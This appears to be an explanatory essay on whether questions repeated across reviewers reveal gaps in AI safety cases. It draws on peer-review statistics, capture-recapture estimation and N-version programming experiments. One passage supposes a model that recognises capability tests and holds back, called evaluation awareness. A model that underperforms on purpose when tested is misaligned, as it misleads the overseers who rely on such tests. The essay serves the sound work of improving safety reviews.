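# Do Repeated Reviewer Questions Reveal Gaps in Safety Arguments?

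## Safety arguments, their reviewers and repeated questions

A repeated question is a question or criticism that two or more reviewers of a safety document raise, or that comes up in reviews of several documents, even if the wording differs. For AI, these documents are mostly safety cases, system cards, risk reports and audits, in which a developer or an outside assessor describes how dangerous a model might be and what the developer has done about it. A repeated question may point to a gap, meaning a missing or inadequate claim, inference or piece of evidence that the safety conclusion needs. It may also arise because the developer left out information or because the reviewers share certain habits.

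No large study of AI safety reviews appears to have separated these causes. The evidence comes from statistics, scientific peer review, experiments in which the faults were known, industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the few published reviews of safety arguments for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

### Safety cases and the documents around them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to a series of British disasters, from the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 to the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Rail, aviation, medicine and defence now use safety cases too.

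In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the parts of an AI safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. The argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim and gives the reader a reason to accept the claim.

In an invented example, a developer claims that its new model cannot break into a company's computer network without human help. As evidence, the developer reports that the model failed all 40 exercises in a set of simulated break-ins. The developer argues that a model able to break into a real network would have solved at least one.

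Authors can easily leave out the argument that links evidence to a safety claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published framework in which evidence directly supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. Readers have to guess why the test results are enough to establish that claim, and several may well ask.

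A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the publishers of system cards, and treats Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" as an equivalent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies often use the older term "model card" for much the same thing. A developer may report the 40 failed exercises in a system card without claiming that the model is safe for any particular use.

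A risk report is closer to a safety case than a system card is, because the developer argues for a conclusion. It covers the risk that the company's models pose across all the company's uses of them, while a system card accompanies one release. In a model audit, people outside the company examine a model, or the company's safety and security practices, and write up what they find.

The type of document affects what a repeated question can mean. A safety case must explain why a model's failure on the exercises implies inability, so if five reviewers ask for that explanation, the developer has left out something required. Five readers of a system card who ask the same question may want an argument that the developer never undertook to give. Outsiders are mostly in the position of the system card's readers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety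 cases an "aspirational north star". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier developers do not give customers safety cases for the models those customers build on.

### Who the reviewers are

Hawkins counts a review as independent when the reviewers took no active part in developing the safety case, whether or not they work for the developer. These reviewers can bring counter-evidence from elsewhere and notice unwritten assumptions.

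Some reviewers work for the company itself. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The UK government's AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have since written sample cases and templates. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check submitted cases for completeness and consistency.

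Outside evaluators work under contract with the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce among these evaluators. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

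Independent commentators have only the public documents. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but judged that it fell short of the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the access as much more restrictive than promised. Reviewers of the same developer's safety arguments can therefore have very different evidence, and some will ask questions that others could answer from a test log.

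### Three kinds of doubt

In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from evidence to claim. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) gives the usual three kinds, and each suggests a question about the invented break-in example.

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false. A reviewer might ask: "Has the model already broken into a company's network in someone else's tests?"
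- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence: "Did the scoring software record some successful break-ins as failures?"
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim might not follow even from sound evidence: "Could the model fail these exercises and still succeed once an attacker gives it better tools?"

Goodenough illustrates undercutting with an example from ordinary software. If engineers run a program that checks code for errors, and it correctly finds none of the kind it can detect, they still cannot conclude that the system is reliable, because such a program cannot detect timing errors or mistakes in the specification.

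A question's kind depends on how the argument is worded. If the developer in the example had written that the model failed all 40 exercises "with the best tools available", the question about tools would challenge the evidence, and a reviewer would classify it as undermining. Two people can therefore raise the same doubt and label it differently, which is a reason to compare the substance of questions before their categories.

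Raising a defeater, or challenge to a safety argument, does not establish that the argument has a gap. Hawkins works through a safety case for an insulin pump whose developers look for challenges to their own argument. One challenge is that users might modify the pump, but the developers' tests show that it is tamper-proof, so the challenge fails. Another is that patients might react to the pump's materials. The developers know of this hazard from earlier pumps but have not listed it, so they have to add it and a corresponding safety claim. Both challenges are reasonable, but only the second exposes a gap.

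Until someone has done this work, it is prudent to treat the doubt as unresolved. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a strict version of that rule, in which a claim counts as unsupported while any defeater challenging it remains unresolved, as does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case.

### When two questions are the same

Reviewers rarely use the same words, so anyone who counts repeated questions needs a rule for deciding which ones match. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies two such rules to reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A strict match restates the same point, while a loose match makes it at another level of detail, as when one reviewer complains that a paper tests on only one dataset and one task, and another suggests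 adding a particular task.

The table applies these rules to the question about better tools in the break-in example.

| Another reviewer asks | Relation to the question about tools |
|---|---|
| "Would the model still fail if it had the software that real attackers use?" | Strict match: the same point in other words |
| "Did the testers do enough to bring out the model's full ability?" | Loose match: the same point, put more generally |
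| "Why do the exercises include no attacks on cloud services?" | Same topic only: a different flaw in the same exercises |

One way to check whether two questions match is to ask whether one fix would settle both. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) defines a criticism as one problem that needs one fix, and matches two criticisms only if they state the same problem in the same part of the paper. Rerunning the 40 exercises with better tools would answer the strictly matching question. It would only partly answer the loosely matching one, because testers can also bring out a model's ability in other ways, such as giving it more attempts. It would not answer the question about cloud services.

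The rule for deciding whether two criticisms match can change the result a great deal. Liu and colleagues took criticisms that a reader could check against the paper and sorted them using checklists that ranged from broad to narrow. With 50 broad items, 22.1% of one reviewer's criticisms fell under an item that another reviewer of the same paper had also raised, but 12.4% did so even when the other review was of a different paper. With 6,000 narrow items, the figures were 2.0% and 0.1%. Over half of the apparent agreement on the broad checklist could therefore arise between people who had not read the same document. A finding that "most reviewers raised concerns about testing" probably reflects the topics reviewers like to raise.

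### One document or many

When several reviewers of one document ask the same question, the repetition is evidence about that document. If four of five reviewers of the break-in case ask about tools, the developer should look at the tools.

When the same question recurs across reviews of many documents, it can point to a problem in the field as a whole. If reviewers ask about tools in every developer's safety case, the likelier problem is that nobody has an accepted way to show that a test brought out a model's full ability. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) collects recurring defeaters for software-controlled machines and groups them into seven broad categories. One category is logical fallacies, which include circular arguments and conclusions based on too little evidence. Such categories show where safety arguments tend to go wrong, but not whether a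 particular argument has the fault.

To help separate a paper's own problems from its reviewers' habits, Liu and colleagues take the agreement between reviewers of the same paper and subtract the agreement expected between reviewers of different papers. For safety arguments, this method would also subtract agreement caused by a weakness that every developer shares, because such a weakness would raise agreement across documents just as a habit does.

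### Why a question comes back

Five explanations compete, and each leads to different expectations about what happens before and after the developer replies.

If a repeated question reveals a real gap, the developer cannot answer it with existing material and must run a new test, narrow the claim or change the system. Reviewers with different backgrounds, including those with full access to the company's records, can be expected to raise it and to stop once the developer has closed the gap.

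The developer may instead have evidence that it did not disclose. If so, it replies quickly with a result older than the question, and the question comes from outsiders but not from employees or on-site evaluators. Sometimes the developer has not disclosed its reasoning, because it considered and dismissed the doubt without writing down why. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the grounds whenever someone dismisses a defeater, so that reviewers can check them. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers judge whether an unanswered question is due to missing evidence or missing access. A developer's assurance that a test exists does not settle the question, because undisclosed evidence can turn out to be weak once somebody sees it.

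When unclear writing causes repeated questions, the answer is already in the document, the developer replies by pointing to a page, and a clearer sentence ends the questions without new evidence. Misreading is common enough to take seriously. Liu and colleagues found that the paper itself clearly refuted 18.2% of the concrete criticisms they assessed. The true share could be lower, because a language model did the judging and used the final versions of the papers, to which authors may have added answers after the review. Some of those errors are surely the reader's fault. But careless mistakes should be scattered across a document, so when several reviewers misread the same passage, the author has reason to suspect that it is unclear.

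Reviewers may also repeat a question because they share training or a checklist. They would then ask it about very different documents, including ones that already answer it, and people from another profession would seldom raise it. The 12.4% agreement between reviews of unrelated papers fits this pattern, although unrelated papers can also share faults. Reviewers can still find a real gap by asking a habitual question, since points usually get onto a checklist because they mattered before.

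The last explanation is that reviewers copy earlier reviews. If so, reviewers who have seen those reviews should repeat their points more often than reviewers who have not, and should also repeat their mistakes and phrasing. Reviews are independent if, given what is in the document, one reviewer raising a point does not make another more likely to raise it. Copying removes this independence, and a shared AI tool can too, even if no reviewer reads another's work.

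Gusev measured overlap between reviews for ICLR, another machine-learning conference, by dividing the number of problems two reviews share by the number in the shorter list. Average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Two reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more if a detector flagged both as AI-written or AI-edited than if it flagged neither. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, so detectable AI text accounts for only part of the change. Gusev does not claim that AI tools caused the rest. Still, five reviewers who consult the same model may provide fewer than five independent readings.

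Several of these causes can act at once. A checklist can prompt the question, vague wording can lead reviewers to ask it again, and the argument can also have a real gap. The developer's reply is usually the best way to tell these causes apart, but the public often never sees it. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins list the lack of public examples and the inability to share data among the reasons there is so little evidence on whether safety cases work. Both obstacles also make it hard to learn what happened after a question was repeated.

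### The gap nobody asks about

A count of repeated questions cannot reveal a shared blind spot, a gap that every reviewer in a group tends to miss. Suppose all the reviewers of the break-in case specialise in network security. They may examine the exercises closely but never ask whether the model recognised them as tests and held back, a possibility researchers study as evaluation awareness. The developer would receive no questions about this possibility, whether it had addressed it or never thought of it.

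Adding more reviewers of the same sort does not help find issues that such reviewers would all miss. Liu and colleagues estimate how many more issues would emerge if a paper had additional reviewers from the same pool, and they note that their estimate excludes points that nobody in the pool would raise.

A well-known example of an inadequate safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, and Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, which Hawkins quotes, found that the safety case "missed the key dangers". Haddon-Cave concluded that proper care in preparing it would have prevented the loss.

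## What repetition can show in theory

Suppose that each of N reviewers, working alone, has the same probability p of noticing a particular gap and asking about it. One reviewer misses the gap with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. With six reviewers, all six miss a gap with p = 0.3 about 12% of the time, and a gap with p = 0.05 about 74% of the time.

A question is repeated only if at least two reviewers notice the gap. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N−1), where the last term is the chance that exactly one reviewer asks. The table gives the results for six reviewers.

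| Chance that any one reviewer notices the gap | Nobody asks | Exactly one asks | Two or more ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | under 1% | 4% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 30% | 58% |
| 0.05 | 74% | 23% | 3% |

Repeated questions therefore point to the gaps that are easy to notice, which may not be the serious ones. Many reviewers of the break-in case might ask why the developer ran only 40 exercises, but few might ask whether the scoring software recorded successful break-ins as failures, a fault that could overturn the conclusion. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) make a similar point about software in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They measure a method's ability to find many faults separately from its ability to find the faults that cause most failures, because a method can have the first ability without the second.

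Adding reviewers raises the chance that somebody notices a gap, but only slowly when the gap is hard to see. If each reviewer has a probability p = 0.3 of noticing a gap, seven reviewers are enough for a better than 90% chance that at least one does, but if p = 0.05, it takes 45.

If the developer answers only questions that a majority of reviewers raise, a larger panel can make the developer more likely to miss a gap. When each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of raising the gap (p = 0.3), a majority of a three-person panel raises it in 22% of cases, and a majority of a five-person panel in 16%.

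### How much a repeated question should count

Reviewers also ask about gaps that don't exist. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, accounts for both possibilities. Suppose that before any review, the break-in argument has a 0.2 probability of a real gap concerning tools, or odds of 1 to 4, and that a reviewer asks about tools with probability 0.5 if the gap is real and 0.1 if it is not. A question is then five times as likely when the gap is real, so each independent question multiplies the odds by five.

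One question brings the odds of a gap to 5 to 4, a probability of about 0.56. Two independent questions raise it to 0.86 and three to 0.97. But if three reviewers copied the question from one source, only one person has really examined the argument, and the probability stays at about 0.56. A developer who sees three similar questions without knowing where they came from cannot tell whether the probability is 0.97 or 0.56.

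Questions that reviewers ask out of habit are weak evidence of a gap, even when reviewers don't copy each other. If each reviewer asks about tools with probability 0.5 when the gap is real and 0.4 when it is not, three reviewers asking independently raises the probability of a gap only from 0.2 to 0.33. So it helps to know how often reviewers ask the same question about other documents.

Reviewers who do not ask the question also provide evidence. With the original figures, if three of six reviewers ask, the probability of a gap is 0.84 instead of 0.97. If only one of the six asks, it falls to 0.06, well below its starting value, because more reviewers would probably have asked if the gap were real.

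That last result depends on the gap being easy to notice. Suppose instead that a reviewer asks with probability 0.05 if the gap is real and 0.01 if it is not. A question is still five times as likely when the gap is real, but the other five reviewers' silence is now very weak evidence against a gap, and the probability of a gap after a single question is about 0.50. A developer should therefore be slow to dismiss a specialist's question just because nobody else raised it.

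These probabilities are invented. To estimate real ones, a developer would need records of past reviews in which somebody later established which suspected gaps were real.

### Estimating how many issues nobody raised

The amount of repetition across a set of reviews can also indicate how much the reviewers missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Suppose one reviewer raises ten issues and another raises eight, including four of the same ones. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's ten issues, or 40%. If the second reviewer's eight issues are also 40% of all the issues, there are 20 in total. The two reviewers raised 14 different issues, so about six remain.

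For larger groups, ecologists often use an estimator called Chao2, which comes from an inequality that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1987. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, explain how it estimates the number of species in an area from repeated surveys. Software engineers have borrowed capture-recapture to estimate the faults left after an inspection. Liu and colleagues apply Chao2 to peer review, treating issues as species and reviewers as surveys, and estimate about 90 issues for a typical NeurIPS paper. They use this version:

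estimated total = S + ((m − 1)/m) × f1(f1 − 1) / (2(f2 + 1))

- S is the number of distinct issues that the reviewers raised between them.
- m is the number of reviewers.
- f1 is the number of issues that exactly one reviewer raised.
- f2 is the number of issues that exactly two reviewers raised.

Suppose six reviewers of the break-in case raise 23 distinct issues. Sixteen come from one reviewer each, four from two reviewers each, and three from three or more. The formula adds (5/6) × (16 × 15)/(2 × 5) = 20 unseen issues, for a total of 43, so the panel has found just over half.

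Issues that nearly every reviewer raises carry almost no information about what the panel missed. Issues that only one or two reviewers raise are more useful because they most resemble the issues that nobody saw. If the same 23 issues had included only four raised by one reviewer each and sixteen raised by two, the formula would have added just 0.3 missed issues, and the review would look almost complete.

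Chao's derivation allows some issues to be easier to notice than others. If a reviewer raises issue i with probability πᵢ, then m reviewers can expect to miss Σ(1 − πᵢ)^m issues altogether. Similar sums give the expected values of f1 and f2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a general rule about sums of products, then links the three:

expected number missed ≥ ((m − 1)/m) × (expected f1)² / (2 × expected f2)

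Chao2 replaces the expected counts with the observed ones. The version above also includes a small bias correction, so it can be calculated when f2 is zero. Because of the ≥ sign, Chao2 estimates a minimum for the true number of issues. The two sides are equal if all issues are equally easy to notice, but the true number can be much higher if some are far harder to notice than others.

The estimate leaves out any issue that this pool of reviewers would never raise. Such an issue has πᵢ = 0, so it is never counted in f1 or f2, however many reviewers take part. If all six reviewers come from a pool of network-security specialists who never think about evaluation awareness, the formula gives 43 whether the safety case has no gaps of that kind or ten of them.

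The counts themselves can also mislead:

- **Matching.** A looser rule might merge eight of the sixteen single-reviewer issues into four pairs. The estimate would fall from 43 to about 22.
- **Mistaken criticisms.** If four of the sixteen were misreadings of the document, removing them would lower the estimate to 30.
- **Copying.** If reviewers copied four of the sixteen from one another, those issues would move from f1 to f2. The estimate would drop to about 29, although nobody had found anything new.

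Copying is the most worrying of these for a safety review, since it makes an incomplete review look more thorough.

### Why separate reviewers miss the same gaps

Even reviewers who never communicate tend to miss the same things. Software engineers worked out why in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, a technique in which several teams separately write the same program and the computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped the teams would make unrelated mistakes, so that most versions would rarely be wrong at once.

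Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies across inputs. In a review, θ is the probability that a reviewer misses a particular gap, and it varies because some gaps are harder to find than others.

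Two separate reviewers both miss a given gap with probability θ². Averaged over all gaps, this becomes:

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var θ

Here E means the average and Var means the variance, which measures how widely θ varies around that average. E[θ]² is the figure you get by assuming that misses are independent. Variance is never negative, so on average the reviewers share at least as many misses as that figure predicts. They share exactly as many only if every gap is equally hard to notice, which is unlikely in any real document.

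Suppose half of the gaps are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses an easy gap with probability 0.1 and a hard one with probability 0.9. The average is 0.5, so independence would imply that two reviewers both miss a gap 25% of the time. The true figure is 41%. Six reviewers would all miss 27% of the gaps, nearly all of them hard, instead of the 1.6% that independence implies.

These reviewers don't influence each other, so for any given gap, whether one finds it is independent of whether another does. But if one reviewer misses a gap, that is evidence that the gap is hard to find, and so that the next reviewer will probably miss it too.

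Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how large an error the assumption of independence could cause. They supposed that an average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000, and asked how many versions would bring the failure rate of the majority vote below one in a billion. The answer was five if the versions failed independently, but allowing for varying difficulty raised it to seventeen. They had assumed the pattern of difficulty for illustration, and engineers seldom know it for a real system, so *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual. In safety reviews, too, the model is better at showing that a calculation is too optimistic than at supplying the right figure.

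The same mathematics applies to mistaken questions. Suppose that when the break-in argument has no gap, there is still a one-in-five chance that the developer wrote the passage on tools confusingly. Each reviewer asks about tools with probability 0.5 if the passage is confusing, and never asks if it is clear. The average probability that a reviewer asks is 0.1, as in the earlier example. But all three members of a panel ask with probability 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.025, rather than the 0.001 expected if their questions were independent. If all three do ask, the probability of a real gap is only about 0.56, the same as after one question. Repeated questions can therefore add no further evidence of a gap even when reviewers don't copy each other, because they all read the same confusing passage.

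### What different methods add

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods. If reviewers using method A miss a gap with probability θ_A, and those using method B miss it with probability θ_B, the chance that one reviewer of each kind misses an average gap is:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

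The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to miss the same gaps and negative if each tends to find the gaps the other misses. When it is negative, the pair does better than it would if the methods missed gaps independently. Two reviewers who use the same method cannot do better than independence on average, because their covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative.

Littlewood and colleagues applied the idea to people searching for faults in a single program, a task that resembles reviewing a safety case more than writing software does. They used data from an experiment with two simulated railway-signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. Twenty-seven computer science students looked for the faults by reading the code, and 36 others tested what the programs did.

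The two groups had trouble with different faults. The testers missed one fault 94% of the time, compared with 15% for the code readers. Another fault was missed by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. The researchers used the individual results to calculate how many faults a pair would miss.

| Pair | Faults that both would miss |
|---|---|
| Two code readers | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 30.6% |
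| One of each | 18.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were independent | 20.6% |

Replacing a code reader with a tester helped even though the testers did worse on their own. The advantage over independence came from only one of the two programs. In the other, the mixed pair missed 19.9% of the faults, compared with 19.4% under independence, but still did better than two people using the same method. The pattern matters more than the exact percentages because the participants were students and there were only sixteen faults in all.

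For the break-in case, this suggests pairing a reviewer who reads the argument with one who examines the test logs. Job titles are a poor guide to whether two reviewers will complement each other, since people from different professions may read the same pages in the same way.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known test of whether separate teams make independent mistakes, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to write a program that would decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million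 more.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

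Differences in background did little to prevent shared faults. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved programs from both universities. Faults made by one participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience caused failures that coincided with those in the program of a student who had none.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said the programs came from a small class project with inadequate testing and no disciplined development process. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment in which programmers removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

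Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, which can defeat a majority vote just as identical faults can. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested whether failures were independent. A later experiment led by NASA did test this, using 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis of independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group that reached that result.

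On the statistical question, Knight and Leveson have the stronger case. The critics predicted that a better process would remove the shared failures, and the NASA result counts against that prediction. However, the experiments all relied on students, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they studied. They also did not claim that using several versions was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that extra versions improve reliability, but no agreement on how much.

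The distinction between faults and failures also applies to reviews. Two reviewers may both miss the question about tools for unrelated reasons, one because they ran out of time and the other because they lack experience with cyberattacks.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to agents running 23 models, and 48 of the programs they wrote passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently. Programs failed together even when different agent systems had written them in different programming languages. Reviewers who consult AI tools from different companies therefore cannot assume that the tools will miss different problems, although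 writing code is a different task from criticising an argument.

Combining programs still helped a great deal. A single program failed an average of 387 tests, while a majority vote among three failed 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures.

Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults they found in their experiment came from ambiguity in the specification. But Ron and colleagues, whose experiment used the same specification, traced many of the shared failures to parts of it that were especially hard or ambiguous.

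## Several reviewers of the same scientific paper

Scientific peer review provides the largest public record of experts separately criticising the same document. Journals and conferences usually ask two to four researchers to assess each submission, and some publish the reviews, so outsiders can count how often reviewers make the same point. A few researchers have also checked whether the recurring points are correct.

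### Different readers, different criticisms

In 1990, Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg published one of the first close counts of reviewers' criticisms, *But the Reviewers Are Making Different Criticisms of My Paper!*, which covered more than 400 reviews of 153 manuscripts from American Psychological Association journals. Two reviewers of the same manuscript rarely made the same criticism. They also rarely contradicted each other, because they mostly wrote about different parts of the work.

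The philosopher Carole Lee argues in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012) that such results do not show that reviewers judge badly. Researchers who study psychological tests tend to treat peer review as a measuring instrument and expect two reviewers to give similar ratings. Peer review does poorly by that standard. In the grant competitions that Lee tabulates, a single reviewer's rating had a reliability between 0.19 and 0.37, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But editors often pick one reviewer for theory and another for statistics, and then have no reason to expect the same comments from both. Even two specialists in the same field who agree that novelty matters can disagree about which features would make a study novel. Lee leaves open how much of the disagreement is reasonable and how much depends on which reviewers an editor happens to choose.

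A developer who chooses reviewers with different expertise should therefore expect few repeated questions. When a statistician and a security engineer object to the same step of an argument, their agreement is better evidence of a gap than the same objection from two statisticians.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, made a more detailed count for 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They split each review into individual criticisms and treated two as the same only if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper.

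On this definition, another human reviewer of the same paper also made 25.8% of a reviewer's criticisms. For 43.8%, the other reviewer at least criticised the same part of the paper. Kim and colleagues also compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in the other, and only 3.4% of those pairs matched. The 25.8% and 3.4% figures are compatible because the average human review contained about nine criticisms, so each criticism had several chances of a match. But a reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude either that reviewers agree about a quarter of the time or that they almost never agree.

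The human figures are also uncertain. A language model did the matching, and the researchers corrected for its error rate using 164 pairs they had labelled by hand. None of those pairs came from two human reviewers. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.4% figure runs from 0% to 7.7%.

### Two committees for every paper

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS gave some papers to two committees that did not communicate. The experiment is best known for showing how often the committees disagreed about which papers to accept. Liu and colleagues went back to the reviews to see how often reviewers disagreed about what was wrong with a paper. They analysed 298 papers with 2,319 reviews, typically seven or eight per paper. A language model split the reviews into 23,920 claims, each about one problem or merit, and grouped claims that made the same point into issues.

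The reviewers of an average paper raised 27 distinct issues. Each reviewer found about five of them, and new reviewers kept finding more.

| Reviewers chosen at random | Share of the paper's known issues that they raise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 6 | 83% |

The known issues are only those that somebody raised. Liu and colleagues used the Chao2 estimator to account for issues that further reviewers would have found. With these included, the share of issues found by one reviewer fell to about 6%, by one committee to 18%, and by all the reviewers together to 31%.

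Of the known issues, 81% were each raised by only one reviewer. If the authors had answered only repeated criticisms, they would have ignored all of these.

The committees agreed somewhat more often when Liu and colleagues counted claims instead of issues, because an issue that many reviewers raise contributes many claims. The other committee made exactly the same claim for 11.9% of a committee's claims, and for 34.3% under a looser rule that accepted a match at any level of detail. Under the looser rule, 40.4% of general judgements recurred, such as that a technique is only a small advance, compared with 30.9% of concrete points that a reader could check in the paper. Reviewers of a safety case may also agree more readily that its testing is "thin" than on which test is missing, although the developer needs to know which test is missing in order to act.

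### Whether repeated criticisms are more often right

If reviewers notice real faults more easily than they imagine false ones, criticisms raised by both committees should be correct more often than the rest. Liu and colleagues tested this on 101 of the papers by asking a language model to check each criticism against the paper. The model could reject a criticism only by quoting at least eight consecutive words of the paper as evidence against it. It could uphold one only if the reviewer had said that something was missing and a search under at least three different terms failed to find it.

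The model upheld 34.1% of the concrete criticisms, rejected 18.2%, and could not clearly settle the rest. It upheld and rejected criticisms raised by both committees at rates within 0.8 percentage points of those for the other criticisms.

Taken at face value, this means that a second committee's agreement should not change anyone's estimate of whether a criticism is correct. That is possible because several reviewers can make the same mistake, as in the earlier example of a confusing passage. One NeurIPS reviewer complained that a paper never mentioned a study by de Haan and others on a closely related problem, but the published version describes it, and other readers could easily have overlooked the same passage.

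The study's design has several limitations. The most important is that authors could revise their papers after acceptance, and the model read only the revised versions. Suppose both committees correctly complain that a paper omits a comparison with an older method. If the authors then add the comparison, the model finds it and the complaint is recorded as wrong. Such revisions could hide a link between repetition and correctness, because authors are probably most likely to add what several reviewers asked for. The effect could be large, since 89.1% of the rejected claims assumed that something was missing.

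The sample also includes only accepted papers. When reviewers agree on a fatal flaw, the conference usually rejects the paper, so the most damaging repeated criticisms are probably missing from the data.

The AI checker also limits what the NeurIPS result can show. It gave the right answer in 48 of 50 test cases, but every case was about whether a paper contained a particular piece of information. Its rules prevented it from upholding any complaint that a proof has a faulty step or that a table contains a wrong number. Many of the most important questions in a safety review are also about whether the argument is correct. A reviewer who asks whether a model could fail 40 exercises and still break into a real network doubts that the conclusion follows, rather than claiming that a passage is missing. The NeurIPS result gives little guidance about such doubts.

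Kim and colleagues avoided two of these problems. They recruited 45 experts in the papers' subfields, who spent 469 hours judging criticisms of the pre-review manuscripts. Kim and colleagues did not report whether criticisms shared by two human reviewers were more often correct. But they also had three AI models review every paper, and compared the AI criticisms that a human reviewer had also made with those that no human had made.

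The experts judged 84.4% of the shared criticisms correct and 81.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But among the correct criticisms, they gave the highest rating for significance to 63.5% of those that a human had also raised and 57.6% of those that no human had, a statistically significant difference.

The experts saw all the reviews of a paper together, so they may have judged a point more important because two reviewers had made it. They agreed with one another on significance only about 60% of the time, compared with 86% for correctness. These papers, too, had all been published.

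Still, two studies with different weaknesses failed to find that repeated criticisms are much more reliable than others. In peer review, repetition seems to be at best a weak sign that a criticism is correct, and perhaps a slightly better sign that it matters. The evidence doesn't rule out a stronger link for fatal flaws.

### What area chairs kept

At NeurIPS, an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a group of papers, reads the reviews and writes a note explaining the decision. Each area chair in the experiment saw only one committee's reviews, so Liu and colleagues could trace which of that committee's issues appeared in the note. The reviewers had raised 18 issues on average, while the note contained about four claims.

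| Reviewers in the committee who raised the issue | Number of issues | Share that reached the area chair's note |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7,607 | 5.7% |
| Two | 783 | 27.1% |
| Three or more | 416 | 56.5% |

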